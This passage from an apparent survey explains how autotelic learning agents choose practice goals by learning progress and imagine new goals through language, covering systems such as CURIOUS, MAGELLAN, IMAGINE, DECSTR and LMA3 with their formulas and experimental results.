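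Go-Explore gives an idea of how much a human description can help. When Ecoffet and colleagues defined cells by the character's position, the room, the level and the keys in hand, they told the program which differences between screens mattered. Its average score on Montezuma's Revenge rose about fifteenfold, to 666,474. This version also averaged 59,494 points on Pitfall, where no earlier method had scored above zero without human demonstrations or a predictable test game. Guided skill discovery, which includes *COLLIE* (2026), also uses human knowledge, in the form of preferences or safety constraints, so that the agent spends less time on behaviour that nobody needs. Language can also widen the range of goals, since an agent can recombine familiar words to describe a scene it has never met, and a teacher can introduce goals that the agent would not have found alone.

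## How does the agent decide which goal to practise next?

The simplest selection rule gives every goal the same chance of being chosen. This wastes practice when most goals are trivial or impossible, which is common in a large goal space. Suppose 80 per cent of an agent's goals are impossible and 0.1 per cent are achievable but very hard. Over 500,000 attempts, the agent would spend about 400,000 on goals it can never reach and about 500 on the very hard ones. It would also keep practising easy goals long after mastering them. To do better, it needs an estimate of what it would gain from practising each goal.

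### Difficulty, novelty and progress

One common rule prefers goals of intermediate difficulty, which the agent reaches on roughly half of its attempts. If it always succeeds or always fails at a goal, another attempt tells it little. *Actor-Curator* (2026), which selects training problems for language models, shows how the rule follows from a standard training method. The model tries the same problem several times, and each attempt affects training according to how far its reward lies from the group's average, measured in standard deviations. If rewards are 1 or 0 and a fraction $p$ of the attempts succeeds, the average size of this signal is

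$$2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

The signal is 1 when half of the attempts succeed, 0.6 when 10 or 90 per cent do, and 0 when all or none do. But a goal's current difficulty does not show whether practice will help. If a robot's goal is to make a tossed coin land heads, it will succeed half the time however much it practises, and this rule would keep choosing that goal.

Other rules prefer novel or uncertain goals. Skew-Fit, for example, reweights scenes so that rare ones are more likely to become goals. Such rules spread practice widely, but they can trap an agent where the world is unpredictable. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) describes a robot that seeks out whatever it predicts worst. It might find that running fast into a wall produces an unpredictable bounce, and keep doing it. *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically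 Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots* (Baranes and Oudeyer, 2013) traces the problem to the assumption, made by many such methods, that the agent can learn every part of its world and has enough time to do so.

Learning progress avoids both traps because the agent prefers goals at which its competence has recently risen or fallen. The agent makes no progress on the coin goal, on goals it has mastered, or on goals it can never reach.

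### Absolute learning progress in numbers

Let $C_t(g)$ be the agent's estimate, at time $t$, of its probability of reaching goal $g$. Absolute learning progress is the size of the change in this estimate between two times:

$$\text{ALP}(g) = |C_t(g) - C_{t-\Delta}(g)|$$

The agent then has to turn progress into a choice. The formula that Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018), in *CURIOUS*, use for this mixes random choice with choice in proportion to progress:

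$$p(g) = \frac{\epsilon}{N} + (1-\epsilon)\,\frac{\text{ALP}(g)}{\sum_j \text{ALP}(j)}$$

$N$ is the number of options, and $\epsilon$ is the share of choices the agent makes at random. These random choices let the agent check on goals where it is currently making no progress.

For example, suppose a robot arm has four goals and tests itself 20 times on each, then practises for a while and tests itself another 20 times. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the formula gives these probabilities:

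| Goal | Earlier successes | Latest successes | Change in competence | Probability of choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touch a point (mastered) | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 | 5% |
| Push a cube (improving) | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 | +0.30 | 65% |
| Lift a cube (being forgotten) | 18 of 20 | 16 of 20 | −0.10 | 25% |
| Move a cube that is out of reach (impossible) | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 | 5% |

The absolute changes add up to 0.40, and pushing accounts for three quarters of that. The robot therefore chooses pushing with probability 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.65. If the formula counted only improvements, pushing would get 0.85 and lifting 0.05, so the robot would hardly practise the skill it was losing. A rule based on difficulty would treat lifting the same whether the robot was getting better or worse at it.

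Small samples make these estimates noisy. With 20 tests each time, luck alone would change the success rate at the coin goal by about 0.13 on average, which is more than the real decline in lifting. With 200 tests each time, that average falls to about 0.04, but the robot needs ten times as many tests to notice a real change. Colas and colleagues acknowledge this delay in their own estimator. The delay can keep an agent practising a goal it has already mastered, or make it slow to notice that a hard goal has become learnable.

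### From better predictions to nested tool use

The first robots to follow learning progress tried to improve their predictions. An early method by Kaplan and Oudeyer compared a robot's recent prediction errors with its earlier ones, whatever it had been doing. That worked when the robot had only one activity, moving its head and predicting where bright points would appear. But a robot with several activities could earn a reward just by switching from one that was hard to predict to one that was easy.

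Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, the 2004 design mentioned earlier, solved this by comparing errors only across similar situations. Oudeyer and colleagues tested it on a robot on a baby's play mat. The robot first spent its time in situations that were easy to learn, then moved on to harder ones, and avoided those where it could learn nothing.

Baranes and Oudeyer then applied learning progress to goals. They point out that a robot that explores its movements may learn ten ways to push a ball forward, when learning to push it in ten directions would be more useful. Their robot picks a target, tries to reach it, and measures how much its attempts at similar targets have improved. It picks more targets from the regions of the goal space where it is improving fastest. They tested this on an arm with many redundant joints, a four-legged walker, and an arm holding a flexible fishing rod. The robots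 learned faster than with random targets and discovered which parts of the goal space were out of reach.

In *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning* (2017), Forestier, Portelas and colleagues used the same principle to have a robot discover how to use one tool to operate another. They placed the robot, a humanoid torso, in front of two joysticks. The right one controlled a toy robot, which could push a tennis ball around a sloping arena. The ball turned on a light when it moved fast enough and made a sound when it touched the edge. The program tracked 15 objects, eight of which the humanoid could not influence. It chose an object at random 20 per cent of the time and otherwise according to learning progress, then drew a random target for that object.

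Each discovery made the next one more likely. Random arm movements moved the left joystick 2.9 per cent of the time. When the robot practised with the left joystick, it moved the right one in 3.3 per cent of attempts. When it practised with the right one, it moved the toy robot in 23 per cent. For each object, the researchers measured exploration as the percentage of possible outcomes the robot produced. The table gives medians over repeated runs.

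| Object | Learning progress | Random object | Hand-made sequence | Ball only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left joystick | 22 | 18 | 26 | 3.3 |
| Right joystick | 18 | 11 | 17 | 0.4 |
| Toy robot | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| Ball | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Light | 3.6 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Sound | 2.8 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.1 |

The robots that aimed only at the ball almost never moved it, because they had no reason to practise with the joysticks first. Choosing goals by learning progress worked clearly better than choosing at random for the joysticks, light and sound, but only slightly better for the ball. It also did about as well as a sequence the researchers had designed from their knowledge of the setup, although in a separate Minecraft experiment a hand-designed sequence had higher medians than learning progress.

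In a simulated version of the experiment, learning progress beat random choice mainly by keeping the agent from wasting time on things it could not control. The arm had to learn to use a stick as a tool, in a scene that also contained ten objects it could not control. When it chose goals by learning progress, the arm moved the stick to 62 per cent of the possible positions, compared with 37 per cent when it chose at random. When Forestier and colleagues removed the ten objects, random choice did about as well as learning progress.

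### Choosing among kinds of goals

The robot with the joysticks stored the movements it had tried and varied them. CURIOUS applied learning progress to a goal-conditioned policy trained by reinforcement learning. It groups goals into modules, each of which covers one kind of goal, such as "push the cube to a target", and has its own achievement function and range of targets. The agent chooses a module according to absolute learning progress and then draws a target within it at random. It estimates its competence only from test episodes, one in every ten, in which it takes no random exploratory actions. Learning progress also guides hindsight relabelling. If a module has a 60 per cent chance of being chosen, 60 per cent of the replayed transitions train the policy on that module.

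Colas and colleagues tried this on a simulated arm with two cubes. In the run they describe in detail, the arm learned to reach, then push, then lift a cube to a target, and finally stack one cube on the other. Around episode 80,000, its competence at lifting dropped for no obvious reason. The drop counted as learning progress, so the agent went back to practising lifting.

To test this response, the researchers shifted one cube's perceived position away from its true one. Agents that followed learning progress recovered 95 per cent of their earlier performance within 43,000 episodes, while agents that chose modules at random needed 78,000. In another test, the researchers added four or seven modules for cubes that the arm could not reach. With seven added, only four of the 11 modules were achievable, so agents that chose at random did just 36 per cent of their practice on them. The advantage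 of following learning progress grew with the number of impossible modules.

CURIOUS uses modules defined by hand. This keeps the number of competence estimates small, but it means that a person decided in advance which goals belong together.

### Predicting competence from words

This approach becomes impractical when an agent has thousands of separate goals stated in words. If it keeps a record for each goal, it must try every goal repeatedly before the records are useful, and practising "grow carrot" does not update its estimate for "grow tomato". Testing every goal at regular intervals would show when practising one goal improves another, but it takes too many extra attempts. Grouping the goals by hand takes fewer attempts, but it can hide differences within a group and misses learning that carries over from one group to another.

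In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) had a language-model agent predict its own competence instead. They cite evidence that people also monitor their learning progress. Each goal consists of an instruction and a starting scene, because an instruction such as "grow lion" may be possible in one scene but not in another.

1. A language model reads the goal and the scene. The program takes the model's internal code for the last token (a word or piece of a word) of this text.
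2. A small neural network turns this code into $C_\theta(g)$, the estimated probability that the agent will succeed. The symbol $\theta$ stands for all the weights that the estimator can adjust.
3. The agent attempts the goal, and the program stores the outcome $r$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. It trains the estimator on the latest 5,000 outcomes, with more weight on recent ones.
4. The program keeps the last 100 versions of the estimator and compares the newest with the oldest:

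$$\text{ALP}(g) = |C_{\theta_t}(g) - C_{\theta_{t-N}}(g)|$$

5. The agent draws its next goal in proportion to this progress. At the start all of its choices are random, and the random share then falls to 20 per cent.

The training in step 3 minimises the binary cross-entropy, a standard loss for yes-or-no predictions:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\,r \log C_\theta(g) + (1-r)\log(1 - C_\theta(g))\,\right]$$

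If the estimator gives a goal a 90 per cent chance of success, the loss is 0.11 when the agent succeeds and 2.30 when it fails, so training makes a large correction after a failure.

Training also changes the codes from step 1. Goals the agent can reach under similar conditions end up with similar codes, so an outcome on one goal shifts the estimates for the others. The program can also compute progress on a goal the agent has never tried, because both the old and new versions of the estimator give a prediction for it. When the researchers froze the language model, so the codes stayed fixed, and trained only the small network, the agent never got beyond the second of four difficulty levels in the test described next.

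### The Little-Zoo test

Gaven and colleagues built a text world called Little-Zoo, in which the agent can walk to objects, pick them up and release them. To grow a plant, it brings water to a seed. It can then feed the plant to a baby herbivore, and feed the grown herbivore to a baby carnivore. Growing a lion from scratch takes at least ten actions, and the agent has a limit of 15. Many goals are impossible because the scene lacks something they need, such as water for growing a cucumber, and the agent has to discover this for itself.

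Of the experiment's 25,000 goals, 80 per cent were impossible, 16 per cent involved grasping an object, 3.2 per cent involved plants, 0.7 per cent herbivores and 0.1 per cent carnivores. The agent was Flan-T5, a model with 248 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. The researchers trained it for 500,000 episodes with each of four selection rules, using eight random seeds for each rule. They counted a category as mastered when the agent succeeded on more than 90 per cent of the goals in that category.

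All four rules led to similar results on grasping. Agents using MAGELLAN went on to master plants, herbivores and carnivores, and did better on all three than agents that chose goals uniformly or kept a separate record for each goal. Neither of those groups mastered every category, and the agents with separate records never mastered carnivores. The agents with separate records tended to stay with one kind of goal they had already met before moving to another, while MAGELLAN's agents soon moved on from plants to herbivores.

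The fourth rule measured progress over groups that the researchers had defined, and its agents learned faster than MAGELLAN's. Random exploration explains much of the difference. When MAGELLAN's agent chooses at random, it draws from all 25,000 goals, so it picks a carnivore goal about once in 1,000 draws. The expert rule first draws one of five groups, so it picks a carnivore goal once in five. The groups also separated possible from impossible goals, a distinction MAGELLAN's agent had to learn. Gaven and colleagues say that the expert rule would have failed completely without that separation. The expert result therefore shows the value of good prior knowledge more than it provides a fair comparison. Still, it exposes a weakness in MAGELLAN, whose agent depends on lucky random draws to discover a new kind of goal. About 92 per cent of the full set of nearly 20 million goals are impossible,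 and the researchers reduced that share for their experiments because random exploration would have taken too long.

The researchers tested whether the predictions generalized by comparing predicted and actual success on goals the agents had not trained on. The table gives the average error over all of training.

| Category | MAGELLAN | Separate record per goal | Expert groups |
|---|---|---|---|
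| Grasp an object | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Grow a plant | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Grow a herbivore | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Grow a carnivore | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Mean | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.09 |

The mean of 0.53 is less informative than it appears. Separate records contain nothing about a new goal, so that method always predicts 0. This prediction is badly wrong for grasping but happens to be right for carnivores, which its agents never learned to grow. The comparison between 0.11 and 0.09 is more informative because it shows that MAGELLAN learned from experience nearly everything that the expert groups provided. MAGELLAN and the expert-group method both overestimated how well the agents would do on new carnivore goals.

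In a final test, Gaven and colleagues stopped training at ten different points, replaced every goal with an unseen one, and trained for another 50,000 episodes under each rule. When the agent had been making progress on carnivores, MAGELLAN used that progress to identify similar goals in the new set and matched the expert groups. When the agent had stopped making progress on any goal, MAGELLAN had no recent progress to generalise from, and the agent found the next learnable goals sooner with the expert groups. Agents that chose goals uniformly lost some of their existing competence on average.

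### Goals with no progress yet

The agent should choose goals by how much it would learn from its next attempts, but all these methods measure past progress. The agent may have progressed rapidly on a goal last week and have little left to learn from it. A goal that the agent has never reached shows no progress, even if it is about to become learnable. In the robot arm example, such a goal would get the same 5 per cent as the cube out of reach. MAGELLAN can transfer evidence from similar goals, but if none of those has shown progress either, the agent can pick the goal only at random.

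*Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026) identifies another problem with choosing the goal on which the agent expects the most progress. Even with perfect predictions, this choice is sure to be best only if all goals matter equally, practising one does not change competence at the others, and practising one does not make later learning easier or harder. The last two conditions rarely hold for an agent that uses a single neural network for all its goals. For example, an agent may have little progress left to make at collecting wood, but it still needs wood to make a wooden pickaxe.

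Their remedy is to ask a language model, once before training, how the goals are related. The model's answers are used in two ways. The first is an estimate $D(m)$ of how much learning goal $m$ would help with other goals that the agent has not yet mastered. In slightly simplified form, the score of a goal is

$$S(m) = \text{ALP}(m)\,[\,w(m) + \alpha D(m)\,]$$

where $w(m)$ is the importance of the goal itself and $\alpha$ sets the weight of its benefits for other goals.

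The language model also names goals that the agent should be able to reach before it is ready for $m$, and gives each a weight. For collecting 64 pieces of wood, it might give 0.7 to collecting 32 pieces and 0.3 to collecting 16. If the agent succeeds at collecting 32 pieces 50 per cent of the time and 16 pieces 90 per cent of the time, the feasibility of the 64-piece goal is the weighted average of these rates, 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.62. The agent can then start to practise the goal before it has ever reached it. The method makes 80 per cent of its choices by the score above, 10 per cent by feasibility and 10 per cent at random.

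The researchers tested the method on 256 goals in Craftax. When all goals counted equally, choosing goals by ordinary learning progress worked better than choosing them uniformly or by intermediate difficulty. The language model's advice sped up early learning slightly but left the final results about the same. The advice helped more when the agent could reuse skills it had learned for other goals as ready-made steps. It then raised the average success rate from 25.5 to 31.3 per cent, and the share of goals that the agent reached at least sometimes from 31.6 to 41.3 per cent.

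The gains were much larger when only one goal counted. After about 1.5 billion steps, agents with the advice reached the dungeon in 44 per cent of attempts, compared with 2 per cent for ordinary learning progress, and placed a furnace in 79 per cent, compared with none. However, this comparison favours the new method, because the ordinary rule did not count progress on the other goals and chose among them at random. The results with equal weights are a better guide for an agent meant to learn a broad range of skills. In the single-goal tests, most of the benefit came from estimating how learning one goal helps with others. The feasibility estimate sometimes made agents learn sooner but did not reliably improve the final result. Pappalardo and colleagues did not model cases in which learning one goal harms another.

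### Other successors to MAGELLAN

*HERAKLES* (Carta, Gaven and colleagues, 2025), from the same team as MAGELLAN, builds on that work. A language model breaks a goal into subgoals, and a smaller network carries them out. An estimator like MAGELLAN's predicts how likely the smaller network is to reach each subgoal from the current situation, and the language model chooses mostly from those with a high estimate. Every subgoal keeps a small minimum chance of being offered to the language model, because a subgoal with a low estimate would otherwise get no practice, and its estimate would never rise.

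The system learned to make a stone pickaxe in Crafter, a simple two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, while the best run of another system got no further than placing a table. All the systems compared used MAGELLAN to choose their main goals, so the result supports using subgoals but does not test the selection rule.

*Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* suggests measuring progress in competence after the agent has adapted to a goal, but leaves this to future work. Its agents adapt to a new goal over several attempts, so measuring progress on the first attempt could miss an improvement in how well they adapt. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) places such self-predictions within wider research on language-model agents that monitor their own reasoning and choose their own strategies.

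The agent cannot add its own goals in either *HERAKLES* or the Craftax experiment. Carta and colleagues assume that some other process has already produced the goals and their achievement functions, and Pappalardo and colleagues used a fixed list of 256 goals.

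## How can language let an agent imagine goals it has never met?

An agent that draws its goals from past camera images rarely sets goals far beyond what it has already seen. Sentences are easier to recombine than images, and a group around Colas and Oudeyer has used them to give agents goals outside their experience. The group starts from the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky's claim that children first use speech with other people and later turn it into a tool for their own thinking.

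### From speech to planning

Vygotsky studied children who talked aloud to themselves during an activity. In *Piaget’s theory of the child’s speech and thought*, a translated chapter of a 1934 book, Vygotsky (1986) reports that this talk at first marked the result of the activity or a turning point in it. Later the talk moved to the middle of the activity and finally to the beginning, where it served as a plan. A child who used to name a drawing after finishing it might now say what it will be before starting.

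Around 1930, psychologists often compared young children with the chimpanzees that Wolfgang Köhler had tested on problems requiring tools. Paul Brainard, for example, weighed a three-year-old's ability to speak against the apes' longer arms. Vygotsky and Luria (1930), in *Tool and symbol in child development*, rejected this comparison. They accepted that infants use simple tools before they can speak, but argued that speech then gives a child's practical actions "a completely different structure".

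*Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2022) sets out a research programme based on Vygotsky's account of how children learn to guide themselves. In his account, a parent directs the child's attention, suggests plans and offers encouragement, which helps the child do more than it could alone. The child gradually learns to give itself the same guidance, first aloud and then in silent inner speech. Colas and colleagues want autotelic agents to internalise guidance the same way, so that they can keep producing it without a teacher.

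Some philosophers think language only conveys thoughts, while others think all thought takes place in language. Colas and colleagues take a middle position and think that people need language to develop some of their mental abilities. This is hard to test in children. A NeurIPS 2020 reviewer of the group's first such agent asked how anyone could separate the effect of learning a language from that of maturing. With a simulated agent, researchers can switch off one use of language and leave everything else the same.

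### What language passes on and what it makes possible

Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, distinguish between a communicative and a cognitive function of language. Through the communicative function, a teacher conveys what is worth doing. If the teacher remarks on a grasped rose but never on the agent's route across the room, the agent will learn goals about roses but not about routes. Words also supply categories. Colours form a continuous range, but an agent that often hears "red" learns to treat the shades in one part of that range alike.

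The agent learns cultural biases along with language, as Colas and colleagues pointed out in 2022. These biases can greatly shorten a search. For example, an agent that needs a knife can look first in the kitchen, where knives usually are. But they can also lead it to overlook good ideas. In astronomy, cultural support for an Earth-centred universe delayed acceptance of the Sun-centred model.

The cognitive function lets the agent form goals the teacher never mentioned, since swapping one word in a sentence can be enough to describe something new. But Teodorescu and Yuan warn that combining words freely produces many goals no agent could achieve.

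### How IMAGINE learns from descriptions

Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, built both functions into an agent called IMAGINE. It acts in Playground, a flat simulated world where it can move and grip objects. Each scene contains three objects drawn from 32 types: ten animals, ten plants, ten pieces of furniture, water and food. Animals grow when the agent brings them food or water, but plants grow only with water.

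A small grammar generates 256 sentences about achievable outcomes, such as "go bottom left", "grasp red cat" and "grow any plant". The teacher, a program that stands in for a parent, describes outcomes and never gives orders or rewards. The researchers held back 64 of the sentences for testing, and the teacher never uses them.

Training works as follows.

1. The agent picks a sentence as its goal. Until it has heard any sentences, it uses random codes instead.
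2. The teacher sets out the objects that the goal requires and fills the rest of the scene with random ones.
3. The agent acts. The teacher then describes the final state with every sentence that fits, except those held back. The agent turns "you grasp red rose" into the goal "grasp red rose".
4. The agent trains its achievement function on these descriptions. Sentences that the teacher used are examples of success in that state, and all other sentences the agent knows are examples of failure.
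5. The agent makes new sentences by swapping words and adds them to its repertoire. Half of its goals now come from the teacher's sentences and half from its own.
6. The agent trains its policy on stored transitions with hindsight relabelling. The program checks 40 candidate sentences, including imagined ones, and for half of the transitions it tries to pick one that the achievement function accepts.

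The achievement function examines each object separately with the same small network, which gives object $i$ a score $r_i$ between 0 and 1 for the goal $g$. In effect, the agent has succeeded if any object scores above one half:

$$R_g(s) = 1 \text{ if } \max_i r_i(s, g) > 0.5, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

All objects share one network, so what it learns from growing a lion can carry over to a tree. The policy also processes objects one by one.

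### Swapping words

The swapping rule comes from research on how children learn to build sentences. If two known sentences differ in only one word, the agent treats the two words as equivalent and exchanges them in other sentences. For example, "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion" make "grasp" and "grow" equivalent, and "grasp any cat" and "grasp red cat" make "any" and "red" equivalent.

| Known sentence | Swap | New sentence | Result |
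|---|---|---|---|
| grasp green tree | grasp → grow | grow green tree | Achievable with water |
| grasp red lamp | grasp → grow | grow red lamp | Grammatical but impossible |
| grasp any blue thing | any → red | grasp red blue thing | Meaningless |

Once the agent has heard everything the teacher has to say, the rule yields 136 new sentences. Of these, 56 are among the 64 held-back goals, and the other 80 are impossible or meaningless. About 41 per cent of the new sentences are therefore achievable goals, although the paper gives the figure as 45. IMAGINE does not use learning progress to choose its goals. Imagined goals take up half of its attempts, so if it picks evenly among them, about 29 per cent of all its attempts go to goals it can never reach.

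### What practising imagined goals achieved

On the sentences the teacher used, the agents succeeded about 95 per cent of the time in new scenes. On the held-back goals, agents that practised imagined goals succeeded 76 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for agents that did not. Colas and colleagues trained ten agents in each condition, and the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

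The clearest change was in how the agents grew plants. The teacher described growing animals but never growing plants, so the agents had not been told that plants could grow or what they needed. When the researchers first asked for a grown plant, the agents brought food or water equally often, as they would for an animal. Once they began to practise goals such as "grow green tree", their achievement function counted an attempt as successful only when the plant grew, so they gradually switched to water. Growing plants accounts for 44 of the 64 held-back goals, so much of the average improvement probably comes from this change.

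To measure exploration, the researchers counted how often an agent did something that a person would see as purposeful over 600 episodes, whether or not it was the agent's current goal. Agents that imagined goals did the things described in the held-back sentences more often than agents that didn't, and did the things the teacher described about as often. The paper plots these counts as curves and gives no averages. Agents that imagined goals also carried water and food to furniture more often, which Colas and colleagues compare to a child trying to feed a doll.

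The researchers then changed the supply of imagined goals to find out which features of it mattered.

| Imagined goals | Held-back goals included | Better on held-back goals than without imagination? |
|---|---|---|
| Word swapping | 56 of 64 | Yes |
| Word swapping, with half of the useful goals removed | About 28 of 64 | Yes |
| Word swapping, with twice as many useless sentences | 56 of 64 | No clear difference |
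| Only the held-back goals | 64 of 64 | Yes, about as much as word swapping |
| Random strings of known words | Almost none | No |

An agent can therefore miss many good goals and still benefit, because practice on some carries over to others. With half of the useful goals removed, agents did about as well on the plant goals they had not imagined as on those they had. But too many useless goals cancel the benefit. With twice as many useless goals, only about a quarter of the imagined goals were achievable. All five versions explored the held-back outcomes more, so more exploration did not always lead to more skill.

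Agents with imagination also needed the teacher less. When the teacher was present for a random tenth of the episodes, they did about as well on the held-back goals as agents without imagination whose teacher was always present. When the teacher was present only for the first tenth of training, the agents with imagination did significantly better than that same comparison group.

### DECSTR: skills first, sentences later

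IMAGINE needs words before it can have a proper goal, whereas infants reach for things long before they talk. *Grounding Language to Autonomously-Acquired Skills via Goal Generation* (Akakzia, Colas and colleagues, 2020) introduced DECSTR, an agent that has goals before it has words. DECSTR controls a simulated robot arm with a red, a green and a blue block. It describes any arrangement of the blocks with nine yes-or-no answers. Three record whether each pair of blocks is close together, and six record whether one block is above another. Of the 2⁹ = 512 combinations of answers, only 35 are physically possible, including pyramids and stacks of three.

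The first phase uses no language. The agent discovers arrangements by moving blocks and chooses its goals from those it has already met, favouring goals where its learning progress is high and its competence is low. It reaches a goal when all nine answers match. A simulated teacher sometimes begins an episode with blocks already stacked, or with one in the gripper. The agent eventually mastered all 35 arrangements, though it took about 1.2 million episodes to reach a 95 per cent success rate.

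The second phase adds sentences. The trained agent moves blocks around, and the teacher describes one change in each episode, such as "put red close_to green". The program trains a goal generator on 5,000 examples, each made up of a starting arrangement, a sentence and a final arrangement. The generator is a variational autoencoder, like the one RIG uses for images, but it also takes the starting arrangement and the sentence as inputs. Each random draw produces an arrangement that should satisfy the sentence. For "put red close_to green", the agent might push the two blocks together, build a pyramid, or make a stack with green between blue and red.

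On average, 16.7 arrangements fit a given starting arrangement and sentence, but the training examples contained only about a fifth of them. The generator still found 90 to 95 per cent of the fitting arrangements in 100 draws, and 93 to 99 per cent of its draws were correct. These ranges cover five tests, some with sentences left out of training. The test of new language was weak, since it used only two sentences and each had close paraphrases in the teacher's list. For instance, "put green on_top_of red" means the same as "put green above red".

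The agent can now follow an instruction by sampling an arrangement that fits it and pursuing that arrangement. If it fails, it can sample another. Akakzia and colleagues compared it with an agent that fed each sentence directly into its policy, as IMAGINE does. That agent had a perfect achievement function but no imagined goals.

| Measure | DECSTR | Sentence fed straight to the policy |
|---|---|---|
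| Success on the first attempt | 89% | 76% |
| Success within five attempts | 99% | 76% |
| Instructions completed in a row | 14.9 | 3.0 |
| Different arrangements when repeating an instruction 50 times | 17.1 | 4.2 |

The last row covers only the instructions that the second agent could follow. Over all instructions, DECSTR averaged 15.6 different arrangements. The second agent always succeeded in moving blocks together or apart but never learned to stack them, so extra attempts did not help it stack. Unequal training may explain part of this gap, since the paper reports only 14,000 episodes for the second agent.

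DECSTR can also follow instructions combined with "and", "or" and "not", because each instruction corresponds to a set of arrangements. For "and", it uses the arrangements that both sets share; for "or", the arrangements in either set; and for "not", the known arrangements outside the set. The agent followed such combinations 74 per cent of the time on its first attempt and 94 per cent within five attempts.

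The language phase depended on the nine answers. In another version, goals were exact block positions. That agent mastered the arrangements in a little over half as many episodes, but its goal generator produced at most 6 per cent of the positions that fitted a sentence, and none for new sentences.

In Vygotsky and Luria's terms, DECSTR models the stage at which practical skill comes before speech. Its sentences only let a teacher request arrangements that the agent has already mastered, so it does not model the later change, when speech begins to guide action. IMAGINE is an attempt to model that change, since the agent's own sentences alter what it practises.

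### How new are the imagined goals?

Colas and colleagues describe IMAGINE's goals as out-of-distribution, meaning outside the range of what the agent has experienced. A second NeurIPS reviewer questioned the term. Any goal the agent has not met is out-of-distribution if the distribution is just a list of its past goals. But a good model of those goals would also give some probability to new combinations of their parts, which would put "grow green tree" within the distribution.

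The goals are new in a limited sense. The teacher never mentioned growing a plant, and the agent learned to do it by setting itself the goal. But the agent cannot go beyond its vocabulary. The researchers kept the word "flower" out of every description, so the swapping rule could never produce the eight held-back goals that contain it. The rule also starts only from the teacher's sentences, which is why it stops at 136. The researchers already knew the test goals, because they had written and withheld them. The goal of carrying water to a lamp was not on their list, but it was impossible to achieve.

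A new sentence helps little unless the agent can tell when it has done what the sentence describes. Colas and colleagues tested the achievement function separately, using the F1 score, which falls with both missed successes and false alarms and equals 1 when there are neither. The function scored 0.98 on sentences from the teacher and 0.64 on the held-back ones, with large differences between runs. Nobody corrects these errors when the agent practises an imagined goal, so it may train on mistaken rewards.

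"Grow green tree" worked because the function received the change in an object's size, and a tree and a lion both get bigger when they grow. If plants in Playground had grown by changing colour, examples of growing animals would not have helped it recognise growing plants. The networks' design mattered just as much. When the researchers replaced the policy that handles objects one by one with an ordinary network, success on the held-back goals was 15 per cent with imagination and 17 per cent without.

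Colas and colleagues suggest training several achievement functions and dropping the imagined goals on which the functions disagree, since they should disagree more about meaningless sentences than meaningful ones. They also suggest choosing imagined goals by learning progress. They tested neither idea in this work.

### What replaced the hand-built grammars

Both systems depend on what their designers wrote by hand. IMAGINE has 256 sentences, and DECSTR has two spatial relations, three blocks and 102 sentences. One reviewer of IMAGINE asked whether every new setting would need its own grammar, and NeurIPS's summary of the reviews called the environment "quite simplistic". Colas and colleagues left out pretrained language models because they wanted to study an agent that starts with no knowledge of language.

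In 2023, members of the group behind IMAGINE concluded that it could imagine only "slight variations of training goals". *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023) replaced the grammar, the simulated teacher and the trained achievement function with a language model that proposed goals, described what the agent had done and judged its success. Newer agents, such as the one in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025), also use a language model to set their own tasks.

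Other researchers write the achievement function as a program. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024) turns games that people invented into short programs that compute a score, then composes new programs to generate new games. People could not tell the new games from human ones when the new programs came from the same regions of program space as the human examples.

In *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026), a language model translates a sentence into such a program. If the goal is to pot a pool ball without touching a cushion, the program checks a list of conditions and rewards the agent with the share that are met. If there are two conditions and the ball drops in after hitting a cushion, the agent gets 0.5. A person can read and correct this program, which is much harder with IMAGINE's neural network. The vocabulary is still limited because the language model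 has to build each program from a library of known patterns.

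## What changes when a large language model supplies the goals?

A large language model is trained on descriptions of far more activities than a hand-built grammar like IMAGINE's can cover. It can take over describing what an attempt achieved, proposing the next goal, and judging whether the agent reached it. If its description leaves out an achievement, the agent may never adopt that achievement as a goal. If it proposes poor goals, the agent wastes practice, and misjudging success rewards the wrong behaviour.

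### LMA3: one model in three roles

LMA3 (Language Model Augmented Autotelic Agent), which Colas and colleagues built in 2023, uses ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) for all three jobs. The agent acts in a text game set in a kitchen with seven pieces of furniture, four tools and seven ingredients. An episode lasts 25 steps, and at each step the agent picks one of the 30 to 50 available commands, such as slicing a potato. The game provides no goals or rewards.

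1. The agent acts, at random in the first episode and in pursuit of a goal after that.
2. The describer reads the record of the episode and lists up to ten goals that the agent achieved, with the step at which it achieved each one. The agent's actual goal does not matter here.
3. The judge reads the same record and decides whether the agent reached its goal, any subgoals, and each goal on the describer's list. This last check is meant to catch achievements that the describer made up.
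4. For each goal that passes, the agent stores the sequence of actions that led to it. If it already has a sequence for that goal, it keeps the shorter one.
5. For the first 4,000 episodes, the agent draws its next goal at random from those it has stored. The proposer then takes over. It sees the previous episode and up to 60 goals that the agent has reached, and combines two to four of them into a larger goal.

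One of the proposer's goals was to serve a fried potato and a roasted apple on a dining chair. To pursue it, the agent replays its stored sequences for frying the potato, cooking the apple and putting both on the chair. In a fifth of cases, it stops the last sequence early. It spends any remaining steps on random actions, favouring those it has rarely tried.

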